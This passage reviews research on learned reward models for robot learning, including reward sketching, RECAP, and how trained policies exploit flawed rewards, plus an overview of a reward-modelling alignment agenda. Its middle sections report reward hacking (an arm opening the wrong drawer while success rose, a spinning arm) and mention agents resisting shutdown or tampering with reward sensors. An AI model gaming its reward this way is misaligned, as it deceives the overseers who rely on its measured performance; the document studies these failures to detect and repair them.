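The finished policy could also insert the key when someone moved the computer during the attempt, which had never happened in training. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, and the actions are relative to the gripper, so the policy depends on where the port appears in the camera's view, not on where it is in the room.

When people correct the reward during practice, a mistaken reward has less time to shape the policy, but somebody has to stay with the robot all day. Cabi and colleagues don't report a run without the 65 extra sketches, so it is unclear how much the sketches contributed.

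### Why one algorithm tolerated a poor reward

In the 2020 simulation study, Konyushkova and colleagues compared D4PG with critic-regularised regression (CRR), another offline algorithm. They trained both on four manipulation tasks, once with the simulator's true reward and once with a learned one. With the true reward, CRR learned more efficiently, but D4PG reached reasonable scores on two tasks and made some progress on the other two. With the learned reward, CRR's performance stayed close to what it had achieved with the true reward, while D4PG learned nothing useful on any task.

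CRR trains its critic on the rewards too, but its actor imitates recorded actions. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\left[w(x,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid x)\right],$$

where $D$ is the stored data and the weight $w$ is larger for actions that the critic rates above the policy's average. In the simplest version, $w$ is 1 for those actions and 0 for all others.

Suppose that recordings of an arm above a block contain two actions, lowering the gripper and waiting. The critic estimates a return of 10 for lowering the gripper and 8 for waiting, but wrongly estimates 25 for swinging sideways into the wall of the basket. D4PG's actor can move towards the swing because it is guided only by the critic's estimate. CRR imitates lowering the gripper because the swing isn't in the recordings. A bad reward can still make CRR imitate the wrong recorded actions, but a person or an earlier policy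 has at least carried out those actions in a similar situation.

Konyushkova and colleagues outline the same explanation, that CRR uses rewards only to train the critic and that its policy loss resembles an imitation loss. They call this an intuitive explanation and say the question needs more study. The comparison used only one of their learned reward models.

This seems to conflict with the 2019 results, where a version of D4PG worked on a real arm with a learned reward. One possible reason is the quality of the reward. The 2019 reward models had learned from about 600 to 1,200 sketched episodes and had gone through two or three rounds of correction for reward delusions (high predicted rewards for undesired behaviour). The store of recorded experience was also much larger. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, but someone with few labels and no chance to correct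 the reward would be safer with an algorithm that stays close to recorded actions.

### Progress and value in recent training

Many recent methods keep this approach, but the policies are now often vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that take images and an instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with such a policy, already trained to imitate people, and use a learned estimate of progress or value to decide which recorded actions it should copy.

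Cao and colleagues use their progress model, Grana, in two ways. For offline reinforcement learning, they train a critic on changes in predicted progress and use the critic's estimates to update the policy. For long assembly tasks, they use a simpler method, in which the policy imitates every action with a high, intermediate or low weight, depending on how much progress followed it. For both a model aeroplane and a model car, this worked better than unweighted imitation of the same recordings. When they compared four reward models on two short tasks, the more accurate ones led to equal or better policies.

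*Dream2Reward* (2026) follows the 2019 procedure more closely, on a smaller scale. A reward model with no further training scores 100 recordings per task, half from people and half from a policy that learned to imitate them. These rewards train a critic, which then adjusts the imitating policy's actions while the robot is running. In 50 trials on each of four tasks, this led to more successes than the same procedure with other reward models.

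The choice of reward model can matter as much as the data did in 2019. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots online with the same algorithm, adding different learned rewards to the simulator's own reward. On 12 tasks, the simulator's reward alone gave 56.8% success. Adding their learned reward raised this to 94.3%, but adding one based on a video generator lowered it to 13.1%. They were testing their own method, and its reward model had learned from a broader collection of videos than the others.

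### RECAP: learning from outcomes

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), from Physical Intelligence, uses the RECAP method to improve a robot policy from its own attempts and from human corrections. People judge whether each finished attempt succeeded, rather than sketching its progress, and a value function learns from these labels which moments helped.

The reward is −1 for every step, except that a successful attempt ends with 0 and a failed one with a large penalty. On successful attempts, the value function therefore learns to predict the negative of the number of steps remaining. Like the 2019 critic, it predicts a distribution, here over 201 possible levels of return.

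The algorithm then estimates how much better or worse each recorded action was than expected. For a stretch of $N$ steps before the end of an attempt, this advantage is

$$A_t = -N + V(x_{t+N}) - V(x_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has got 70 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is $-50 - 230 + 300 = 20$. If the prediction had fallen only to 280, the advantage would be −30. An action that takes up steps without bringing the robot closer to the goal gets a negative advantage.

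RECAP gives each training action a positive or negative text label, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task. The policy learns to produce the kind of action that matches the label it is given. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. CRR mostly ignores poor actions, whereas RECAP keeps them as examples for the negative label. RECAP always labels actions from human corrections as positive, on the assumption that the corrections are good.

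Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, the policy first learns from demonstrations and then goes through one or more rounds of practice. After each round, the researchers retrain the value function on all the data for that task and use it to relabel the recorded actions. On average, a round takes about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

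The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. In the first version of the paper (2025), the time limits were 200 seconds for a double espresso, 200 seconds for a T-shirt or pair of shorts, 500 seconds for more varied laundry and 600 seconds for a box. Raters judged several aspects of quality, which together determined whether an attempt counted as a success.

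Practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved their failure rates, compared with the policy trained only on demonstrations for the task. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Two of the experiments used no human corrections, so they show most directly that a learned value can improve a policy from yes-or-no outcomes alone. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, and its successes per hour rose by 50%. In the other, the shirt started in a position where the earlier policy often failed, and it counted as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

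On box assembly, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. The success rate rose in both rounds, but successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry data with two other algorithms. One weighted imitation by advantage, much as CRR does, and reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. The other, a standard policy-gradient method, needed very small updates to remain stable and still did poorly. How an algorithm uses a value estimate therefore matters, even with the same data and estimate.

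RECAP still depends on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also explores little, because new behaviour comes only from random variation in the policy and from human corrections. Physical Intelligence has since developed a faster method for learning a single difficult step, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. It trains a small part of the system with hours or even minutes of practice.

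### An outside test of RECAP

Another team tested its own adaptation of RECAP in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), with a different base policy and only one round of training. Each policy had 120 trials per task on two robots that had not supplied training data. Average success across five tasks rose from 81.0% to about 86%. On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success fell from 79.2% (95% interval 71% to 85%) to 75.0% (67% to 82%). The drop could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. One round may have been too few, although a single round at Physical Intelligence raised the success rate for box assembly.

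The same team's own method reached an average success rate of 97.3% without a value function or a progress model. People only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searched successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy on those moments more often. On phone packing with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% when the policy imitated all successful attempts equally.

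This suggests that a policy may not need to learn from a numerical estimate of progress if it has enough successful attempts to copy. But the method depended on a lot of experience. Success at phone packing reached 98.3% with 96 robots, which recorded 9,834 attempts in one day. With eight robots, success at both phone packing and stool assembly fell below its starting level.

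## Finding and repairing rewards that a policy exploits

The first policies that Cabi and colleagues trained for a task often exploited reward delusions, collecting high scores for behaviour that nobody wanted. Delusions were common in early rounds, when the sketches covered too few of the situations a policy could reach. Before the next round of training, a person sketched some of the episodes where a delusion appeared in order to repair it. The reward predictions were usually satisfactory after two or three rounds, although the researchers give no figures for how much each round helped.

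A new sketch may correct a delusion only partly. Suppose a policy learns to press the green block against the side of the red one, and the network scores this at 0.92 because it looks like a stack from most of the cameras. A flat, low sketch lowers the score only to 0.7, which may still be higher than the score for lifting the block. As with other failures, it helps to sketch episodes that also show some real progress, so that the ranking loss can compare that progress with the exploit.

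### Why training finds the errors

Training a policy is an effective way to find a reward model's errors, because training selects whatever behaviour scores highest. Suppose a policy could settle on any of 100 behaviours that all deserve a score of 0.3, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.25, so the highest score will be about 0.55, and the policy will learn the behaviour that receives it.

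A learned reward function also tends to make larger errors on behaviour unlike anything in its training data, so a policy trained to maximise its score often ends up behaving in such ways. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target. A network learned a reward function from 52,326 pairs of attempts, which had been compared by a program that knew the true reward. The learned function ordered 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly. But the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast, reaching the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward.

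The network gave the spinning policy an average total reward of 45.0 and the good policy 3.4, so the training algorithm had succeeded in increasing the learned reward. In the recorded attempts, faster movement was associated with slightly higher reward, and none of the attempts showed such fast spinning.

### When a rising success rate hides the failure

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that exploited a reward while their success rate rose, which is harder to notice than a success rate of 10%.

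A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm pulls it more than 20 millimetres further and fails to open the middle one, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each resulting policy on the same 512 cases.

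They compared several sources of reward, including Robometer's success probability for the last frame, RoboReward's score for the attempt, and the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
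| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure, 1.6, is within the margin of error, so training on the true outcome raised only success. With Robometer, wrong-object failures rose in all five runs. Some successful attempts opened both drawers. With those included, the share of attempts in which the arm pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 15.7 points.

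Robometer uses its predictions differently, rewarding predicted progress at each step and ending the episode once the success probability passes 0.6. This method raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

The researchers also ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

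| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common with the Robometer reward than with the simulator's measurement, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The interval is wide, but each of the three Robometer runs had 9 to 11 such failures in 40 trials, while the three runs with the simulator's measurement had 3 to 5.

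### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, a researcher would normally check whether the reward model scores successes above failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

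The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these and 352 others, so $\lambda = 72/424 \approx 0.17$. The AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$. In most of those 352 attempts the arm achieved little, which made them easy to distinguish from successes, and they dominated the average.

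The other usual check is whether success rises during training, and it did.

Robometer apparently recognises that a drawer is opening without checking which one. Luo and colleagues gave it the same video frames with different instructions. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave attempts that had opened the middle drawer an average score of 0.75, higher than the 0.60 it gave attempts that had opened the upper one. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every average fell below 0.02.

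Robometer's training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction. But Liang and colleagues took the video and instruction in each of these pairs from different tasks across the whole dataset, so the model could probably reject most of them without identifying which of two drawers an instruction referred to.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

Many training methods limit how far a policy may move from its starting point. They maximise

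$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\tau$ is a whole attempt, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ is the new one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two policies' attempts differ, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

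Each attempt becomes more or less common depending on its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the changes larger. Take an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer. Let $\bar r_c$ be the average reward of the starting policy's attempts with that outcome, and $\bar r$ the average over all its attempts. If $\beta$ is large, the outcome's share of attempts changes from $p_0(c)$ to approximately

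$$p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right).$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all the attempts it can displace, even if it scores no higher than success.

Take a made-up policy with three outcomes, and assume that all attempts with the same outcome get the same reward.

| Outcome | Reward | Share at the start | Share at $\beta = 0.5$ | Share at $\beta = 0.1$ | Share at $\beta = 0.02$ |
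|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 0.65 | 20% | 34.8% | 67.7% | 94.2% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 0.60 | 15% | 23.6% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Achieves little | 0.15 | 65% | 41.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The average reward at the start is $0.2 \times 0.65 + 0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.65 \times 0.15 \approx 0.32$. For $\beta = 0.5$, the new weights are $0.2e^{1.3} = 0.734$, $0.15e^{1.2} = 0.498$ and $0.65e^{0.3} = 0.877$, and dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the table. Attempts that open either drawer become more common, and attempts that achieve little become rarer. The share of attempts that open the wrong drawer stops growing once the average reward passes 0.60, the reward for opening the wrong drawer. Very strong optimisation nearly eliminates these attempts because opening the correct drawer scores slightly higher.

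If the wrong drawer scored 0.70 instead, success would rise to 44.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, then fall to 9.9% at $\beta = 0.02$ as the policy chose the wrong drawer more often. Luo and colleagues saw the same kind of fall in a more limited experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that shapes its movements. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

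In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, similar to the values in the made-up table. From the initial attempts, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Some difference is expected because the formula only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, while real training also produces new behaviour.

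### Predicting exploitation before training

Luo and colleagues tested the rule by predicting results on another task before training any policy on it. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often. The scores of decoy stacks should therefore be compared with those of target stacks rather than with those of all attempts.

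Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position. When the target was in the first position and a nearly red decoy was in the second, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that the policy would learn to exploit this difference, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% during training. Training on the true outcome eliminated decoy stacks.

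The researchers predicted that the policy would not exploit the reward if the two cubes swapped places, or if the target stayed in the first position but training mixed the nearly red decoy with a blue one. In both cases, training with Robometer reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero and raised success above 80%, so swapping the two cubes was enough to make a harmful reward useful.

This can be checked before training by labelling the outcome of each of the initial policy's attempts and comparing the average reward for each outcome. The check took 120 to 512 attempts and predicted correctly in all nine of the main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. It can only predict failures that somebody thinks to label and that the initial policy already produces. For example, it would not have predicted the spinning arm if the initial policy never spun.

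### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues repair the reward by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, then renders the frames again. If the arm pulled the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the new images show the arm moving but the drawer staying still.

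With this change, wrong-object failures averaged 0.19 on the initial policy's attempts, below the overall average of 0.27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. In the stacking arrangement that Robometer had made worse, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no decoy stacks. On the real arm, the new policies succeeded about as often as those trained with ordinary Robometer, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

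A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre, did not work on the drawer task. The arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so the rule cancelled the reward for nearly all of them. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore the scene, and it hides side effects from the reward model. If the arm knocked over a glass on the way to the drawer, the program would stand the glass up again before scoring the attempt.

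### Low average error and high regret

A reward model can fail in this way even if its average error is very small. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's true return and the best possible return.

Whether an error is low enough depends on how well the data cover what a policy might do. Suppose the average error is $\varepsilon$, and every combination of situation and action makes up at least a share $p$ of the data. The error for any one combination is then at most $\varepsilon/p$, because a larger error there would by itself raise the average above $\varepsilon$. Adding up discounted errors over an endless episode, the policy with the highest predicted return has a regret of at most

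$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{p(1-\gamma)}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because the model's estimate can be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. If $p = 0.001$, limiting the regret to 10 requires an average error of at most 0.00005. With camera images, many possible situations never appear in the data, so the condition fails and the bound gives no guarantee.

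Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows a block wedged in the corner of the basket, and the network scores it at 0.95 instead of 0.05. If every other score is perfect, the average error is only 0.0009. But a policy that wedges the block and leaves it there would collect a reward of 0.95 at every remaining step.

This is a worst case, and accuracy is still a useful guide in practice. Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, trained policies on three simulated tasks with versions of a reward model that differed in accuracy. The reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated with the policies' performance, with a coefficient of 0.83.

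### Learning the wrong cause

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely coincides with good behaviour in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game where the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. A held-out test won't reveal the problem if the coin is always on the right in the test too.

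In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. Most recorded attempts approached from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. This rewards getting closer while the spoon is in front of the face, but behind the mouth the signed distance is negative and keeps falling, so the network gave even higher rewards for moving the spoon behind the head. The network ordered 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy trained on its rewards succeeded in 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for a policy trained on the true reward.

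In the same task, one reward network had no data about where the food was, although the judgements depended on it. The policy trained with this network moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts. A policy that also had no data about the food, but learned from the true reward, succeeded in 99%. In reward sketching, the reward network should therefore receive every camera view that the annotators use.

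In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately created causal confusion. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. A network trained on camera images and comparisons ordered 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 16.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was mostly relying on colour.

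Their remedy is to attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". One network turns an attempt into a vector $\phi$, and a language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$. The method splits the attempt's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

The version that worked best here trains the first part to account for the preference and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. When the training data had two tasks, one with larger red cubes and the other with larger blue ones, accuracy after the colour swap was 70.7% with reasons and 16.7% without. With four tasks, it was 96.0% with reasons and 53.3% without, so more varied data also helped.

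A program supplied the reasons, and people may give vaguer ones. Not every comparison needs a reason, though. In a version that used measurements of the scene instead of images, a network given reasons for a quarter of the comparisons reached 78.3% accuracy after the swap, compared with 54.0% for a network given none.

A sketch doesn't explain why the annotator's judgement of progress rises or falls, so the reward model may learn to reward features that usually accompany progress. Annotators can reduce this risk by sketching episodes in which those features are absent or appear without progress, such as attempts in which the larger cube is blue instead of its usual colour.

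### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Main cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch the bad episodes | About a minute per episode, then retraining | A report of success without figures, and mixed results from related methods | Only corrects behaviour that somebody has noticed |
| Add hard negatives | Computing time, with little or no human labelling | Large gains in accuracy | The examples may miss the distinction that matters |
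| Use several reward models | Training and running each model | Little direct evidence for robots | The models can share an error |
| Stay near known behaviour | Almost nothing | Helps language models, mixed for simulated robots | Keeps bad behaviour that the policy already has |
| Check outcomes independently | Labels for many attempts, or sensors | Strong in simulation, with support from a real arm | Only measures the outcomes that somebody has defined |

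The best evidence that labels on bad episodes help comes from a success classifier that Luo and colleagues trained for the drawer task. They trained it on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, 288 of which came from policies built earlier in development, including some that had optimised a learned reward. They then used the classifier as the reward for a policy that had already trained with both RoboReward and Robometer. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points. When the same policy trained with Robometer as the reward instead, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two rewards was no better than using the classifier alone.

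Tien and colleagues had less success with new labels. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with older attempts, and continued training. The reward network remained accurate on test data, but the policy still performed poorly. They don't explain why. The reason may be that comparisons of whole attempts don't show which moments were bad, whereas a sketch does.

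Hard negatives are examples of failure that resemble success, such as the videos with changed instructions or early endings in RoboReward's training data. On the model's 1-to-5 scale, the smaller version's average error was 0.845 when trained on both kinds, 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 with neither. *CounterAlign* (2026) also uses mismatched instructions, pairing them with expert actions to learn a reward for offline reinforcement learning. The method made policies more robust to changes in object positions and tasks, without new recordings or labels.

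RoboReward and Robometer were both trained on examples with mismatched instructions, yet both led policies to open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples that show the same action on another object in the same scene. They did not train a reward model on such examples, so it is unclear how much this would help.

A policy can learn from the lowest score that several reward models give, which protects it when one model overrates a behaviour and another does not. Luo and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) in support of such ensembles. In the drawer task, however, Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-object failures above the average attempt. Both models started from versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, so they may have inherited the same weakness.

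The penalty for moving away from the starting policy has only one setting, but it can reduce the benefit of training along with the harm. Luo and colleagues measured both in one group of policies as they moved away from the starting policy. At about a fifth of the final distance, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. By the end, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8 points. Policies that learned from the success classifier moved slightly further with no increase in wrong-object failures.

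The penalty should work better against behaviour that the starting policy never shows, such as the spinning arm. But when Tien and colleagues added such a penalty, performance got even worse. They estimated the distance with a separate network that they kept fixed during training, and the policy exploited that network's errors too.

For language models, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model. With a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the penalty.

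Researchers still need to measure outcomes separately from the reward after any of these repairs. In simulation, a program can do this by reading the positions of objects. On a real robot, a person can watch videos of the initial policy and each later one, and count specific failures as well as successes. Luo and colleagues' 120 trials per condition were enough to detect a difference of 14 points, but detecting a smaller increase in how often a failure occurs would take more trials.

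## What task judgements can say about what an agent should value

Fixing an exploited reward depends on somebody noticing that the robot did something wrong, which is easy when it opens the wrong drawer. Some researchers hope that the same kind of judgement can also teach agents what people want in general. That is much more ambitious than using sketches to teach a robot to stack blocks.

### Reward modelling as a route to alignment

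Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base a research agenda on this claim in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They ask how to create agents that behave as their users intend, which they call the agent alignment problem. They propose training a reward model on the user's feedback to capture what the agent should achieve, and using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. Researchers can therefore examine the objective separately from the behaviour.

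The agenda assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as networks learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that people can often evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce it. If so, an agent could become better at a task than the person who judges it.

In principle, a reward model could also cover safety. Leike and colleagues list behaviour that users would not want, such as causing side effects, resisting being switched off and cheating when nobody is watching. If any behaviour avoids all of these, then some reward function rewards only that behaviour. This argument shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not that anyone can learn it. They expect five obstacles:

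- *Amount of feedback.* People may not be able to supply enough judgements at a reasonable cost.
- *Feedback distribution.* The reward model has to be right about situations the agent has not yet reached.
- *Reward hacking.* The agent may find behaviour that the model overrates, or interfere with the cameras or software that produce the reward.
- *Unacceptable outcomes.* Some mistakes must not happen even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient.
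- *The reward-result gap.* Even with a correct reward, training may produce an agent that behaves as if it had a different one.

Some tasks are also too long or too technical for people to judge unaided. For these, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate harder ones. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read a whole book to give one judgement. Helper agents can make this easier by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each helper's task is easier than writing the novel, so people can train it with ordinary reward modelling.

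The helpers have to evaluate every quality that matters, because the new agent may sacrifice any they miss. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the helpers' small mistakes grow or shrink from one stage to the next. They present the agenda as a set of questions to investigate and warn that it may not succeed.

### How far sketching supports the claim

Reward sketching provides small-scale evidence for both assumptions. A network learned from the curves people drew what counts as progress in stacking, and Cabi and colleagues report that their policies sometimes outperformed the human operators.

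A sketch demands more of the annotator than a success label. Leike and colleagues point out that people need to know roughly how to do a task well to give feedback about value, and a progress curve resembles a value. An annotator without that knowledge may lower the curve when the robot makes a necessary move that looks like a setback.

The tasks also suited this method because people could see progress, everyone understood the goal in the same way, and new sketches could correct a bad reward. Any of these conditions can be missing in other tasks.

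Reward sketching can fail when progress isn't visible. For example, if a robot is gluing a leg onto a chair, too little glue looks the same as enough, so the annotator would draw the same curve for both attempts, even though the joint with too little glue fails a month later. A helper agent that tested the joint's strength could solve this, but only if somebody realised that strength needed testing.

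A robot might be given a long-term goal that people disagree about, such as keeping a kitchen tidy for a year. One housemate wants the worktop empty, another wants the coffee machine within reach, and both may change their minds. Unlike a 20-second stacking attempt, a year of tidying has no end state that everyone would recognise as success, so there is no obvious place for the green band.

Finally, re-sketching works only after the policy has made a mistake. A dropped block does no harm, but if the robot is carrying hot oil past a child, people have to teach it about spills beforehand. They can do this with staged or simulated spills, but these will cover only the accidents people think of.

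### A finished stack and a scratched table

A progress sketch answers the question "is this task done?" It doesn't answer "is this worth doing, and at what cost?"

Suppose the arm works on a wooden table and can either lift the green block or drag it. Dragging saves three seconds but scratches the wood. An annotator who draws progress, as instructed, gives the finished stack 0.9 in both cases. If the unfinished task scores 0.5 during those three seconds and the robot acts ten times a second, dragging earns $30 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 12$ more reward in total. Training therefore favours dragging, although nobody judged the scratch acceptable.

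An annotator who notices the scratch could lower the curve to 0.6. But the training loss treats any frame below 0.85 as unfinished, so the sketch would wrongly imply that the blocks aren't stacked. The annotator also can't tell from the video how far to lower the curve, because that depends on what the table is worth and why anyone wants the blocks stacked.

On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an attempt starts near 0, so the curve cannot fall far enough to show that the robot would have done better not to start. A scale from −1 to 1 could show this if the instructions reserved negative values for harm. Asking about damage separately, as people did when they named their own criteria for the toast task, would at least record the scratch.

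Instructions alone don't solve the problem, as the collision between the lid and the bowl in Tian and colleagues' tests showed. Most things a robot can damage won't be mentioned in the instruction.

### Many rewards fit the same judgements

Even on the question people do answer, their judgements may fit more than one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much remains open with unlimited data. Let $f(R)$ be the data that people would produce if their true reward function were $R$, and $g(R)$ the result we want, such as the best policy. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if

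$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In words, any two reward functions that the data can't separate have to lead to the same policy.

Noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones. If people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, how often they prefer one clip to another shows the size of the difference in reward, so a 73% preference means a gap of 1. Unlimited comparisons between clips of all lengths then determine the reward for everything that can happen. If people never make mistakes, their choices show only which clip is better, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results, because the best policy then depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Sketching has the same ambiguity by design, because its ranking loss mostly ignores the size of the differences.

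For most other kinds of data, the ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy as long as the environment stays the same, but it can matter a great deal when the environment changes. For example, a released block might stay on the stack half the time and slide off half the time, after which the episode ends. One reward function gives 1 if the block stays and 0 if it slides off, and another gives the reverse. Letting go has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so we would expect the same behaviour from a person demonstrating the task under either. If the blocks are replaced with rubber ones that stay 90% of the time, the expected reward of letting go becomes 0.9 under the first function and 0.1 under the second.

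Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, demonstrations from the old one put no limit on its expected reward there. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on what happens after the action. Sketches do better than demonstrations in this example because the annotator sees whether the block stayed and draws the curve accordingly.

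Economists have the same problem when they infer what people value from what they choose. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the probabilities $\pi$ of two actions in a situation $s$ reveal only the difference between their values:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Recovering more than that takes further assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that learning from comparisons can produce useful policies, but that the reward behind them is only partly determined, depends on how researchers combine people's answers, and is limited to the situations that people compared.

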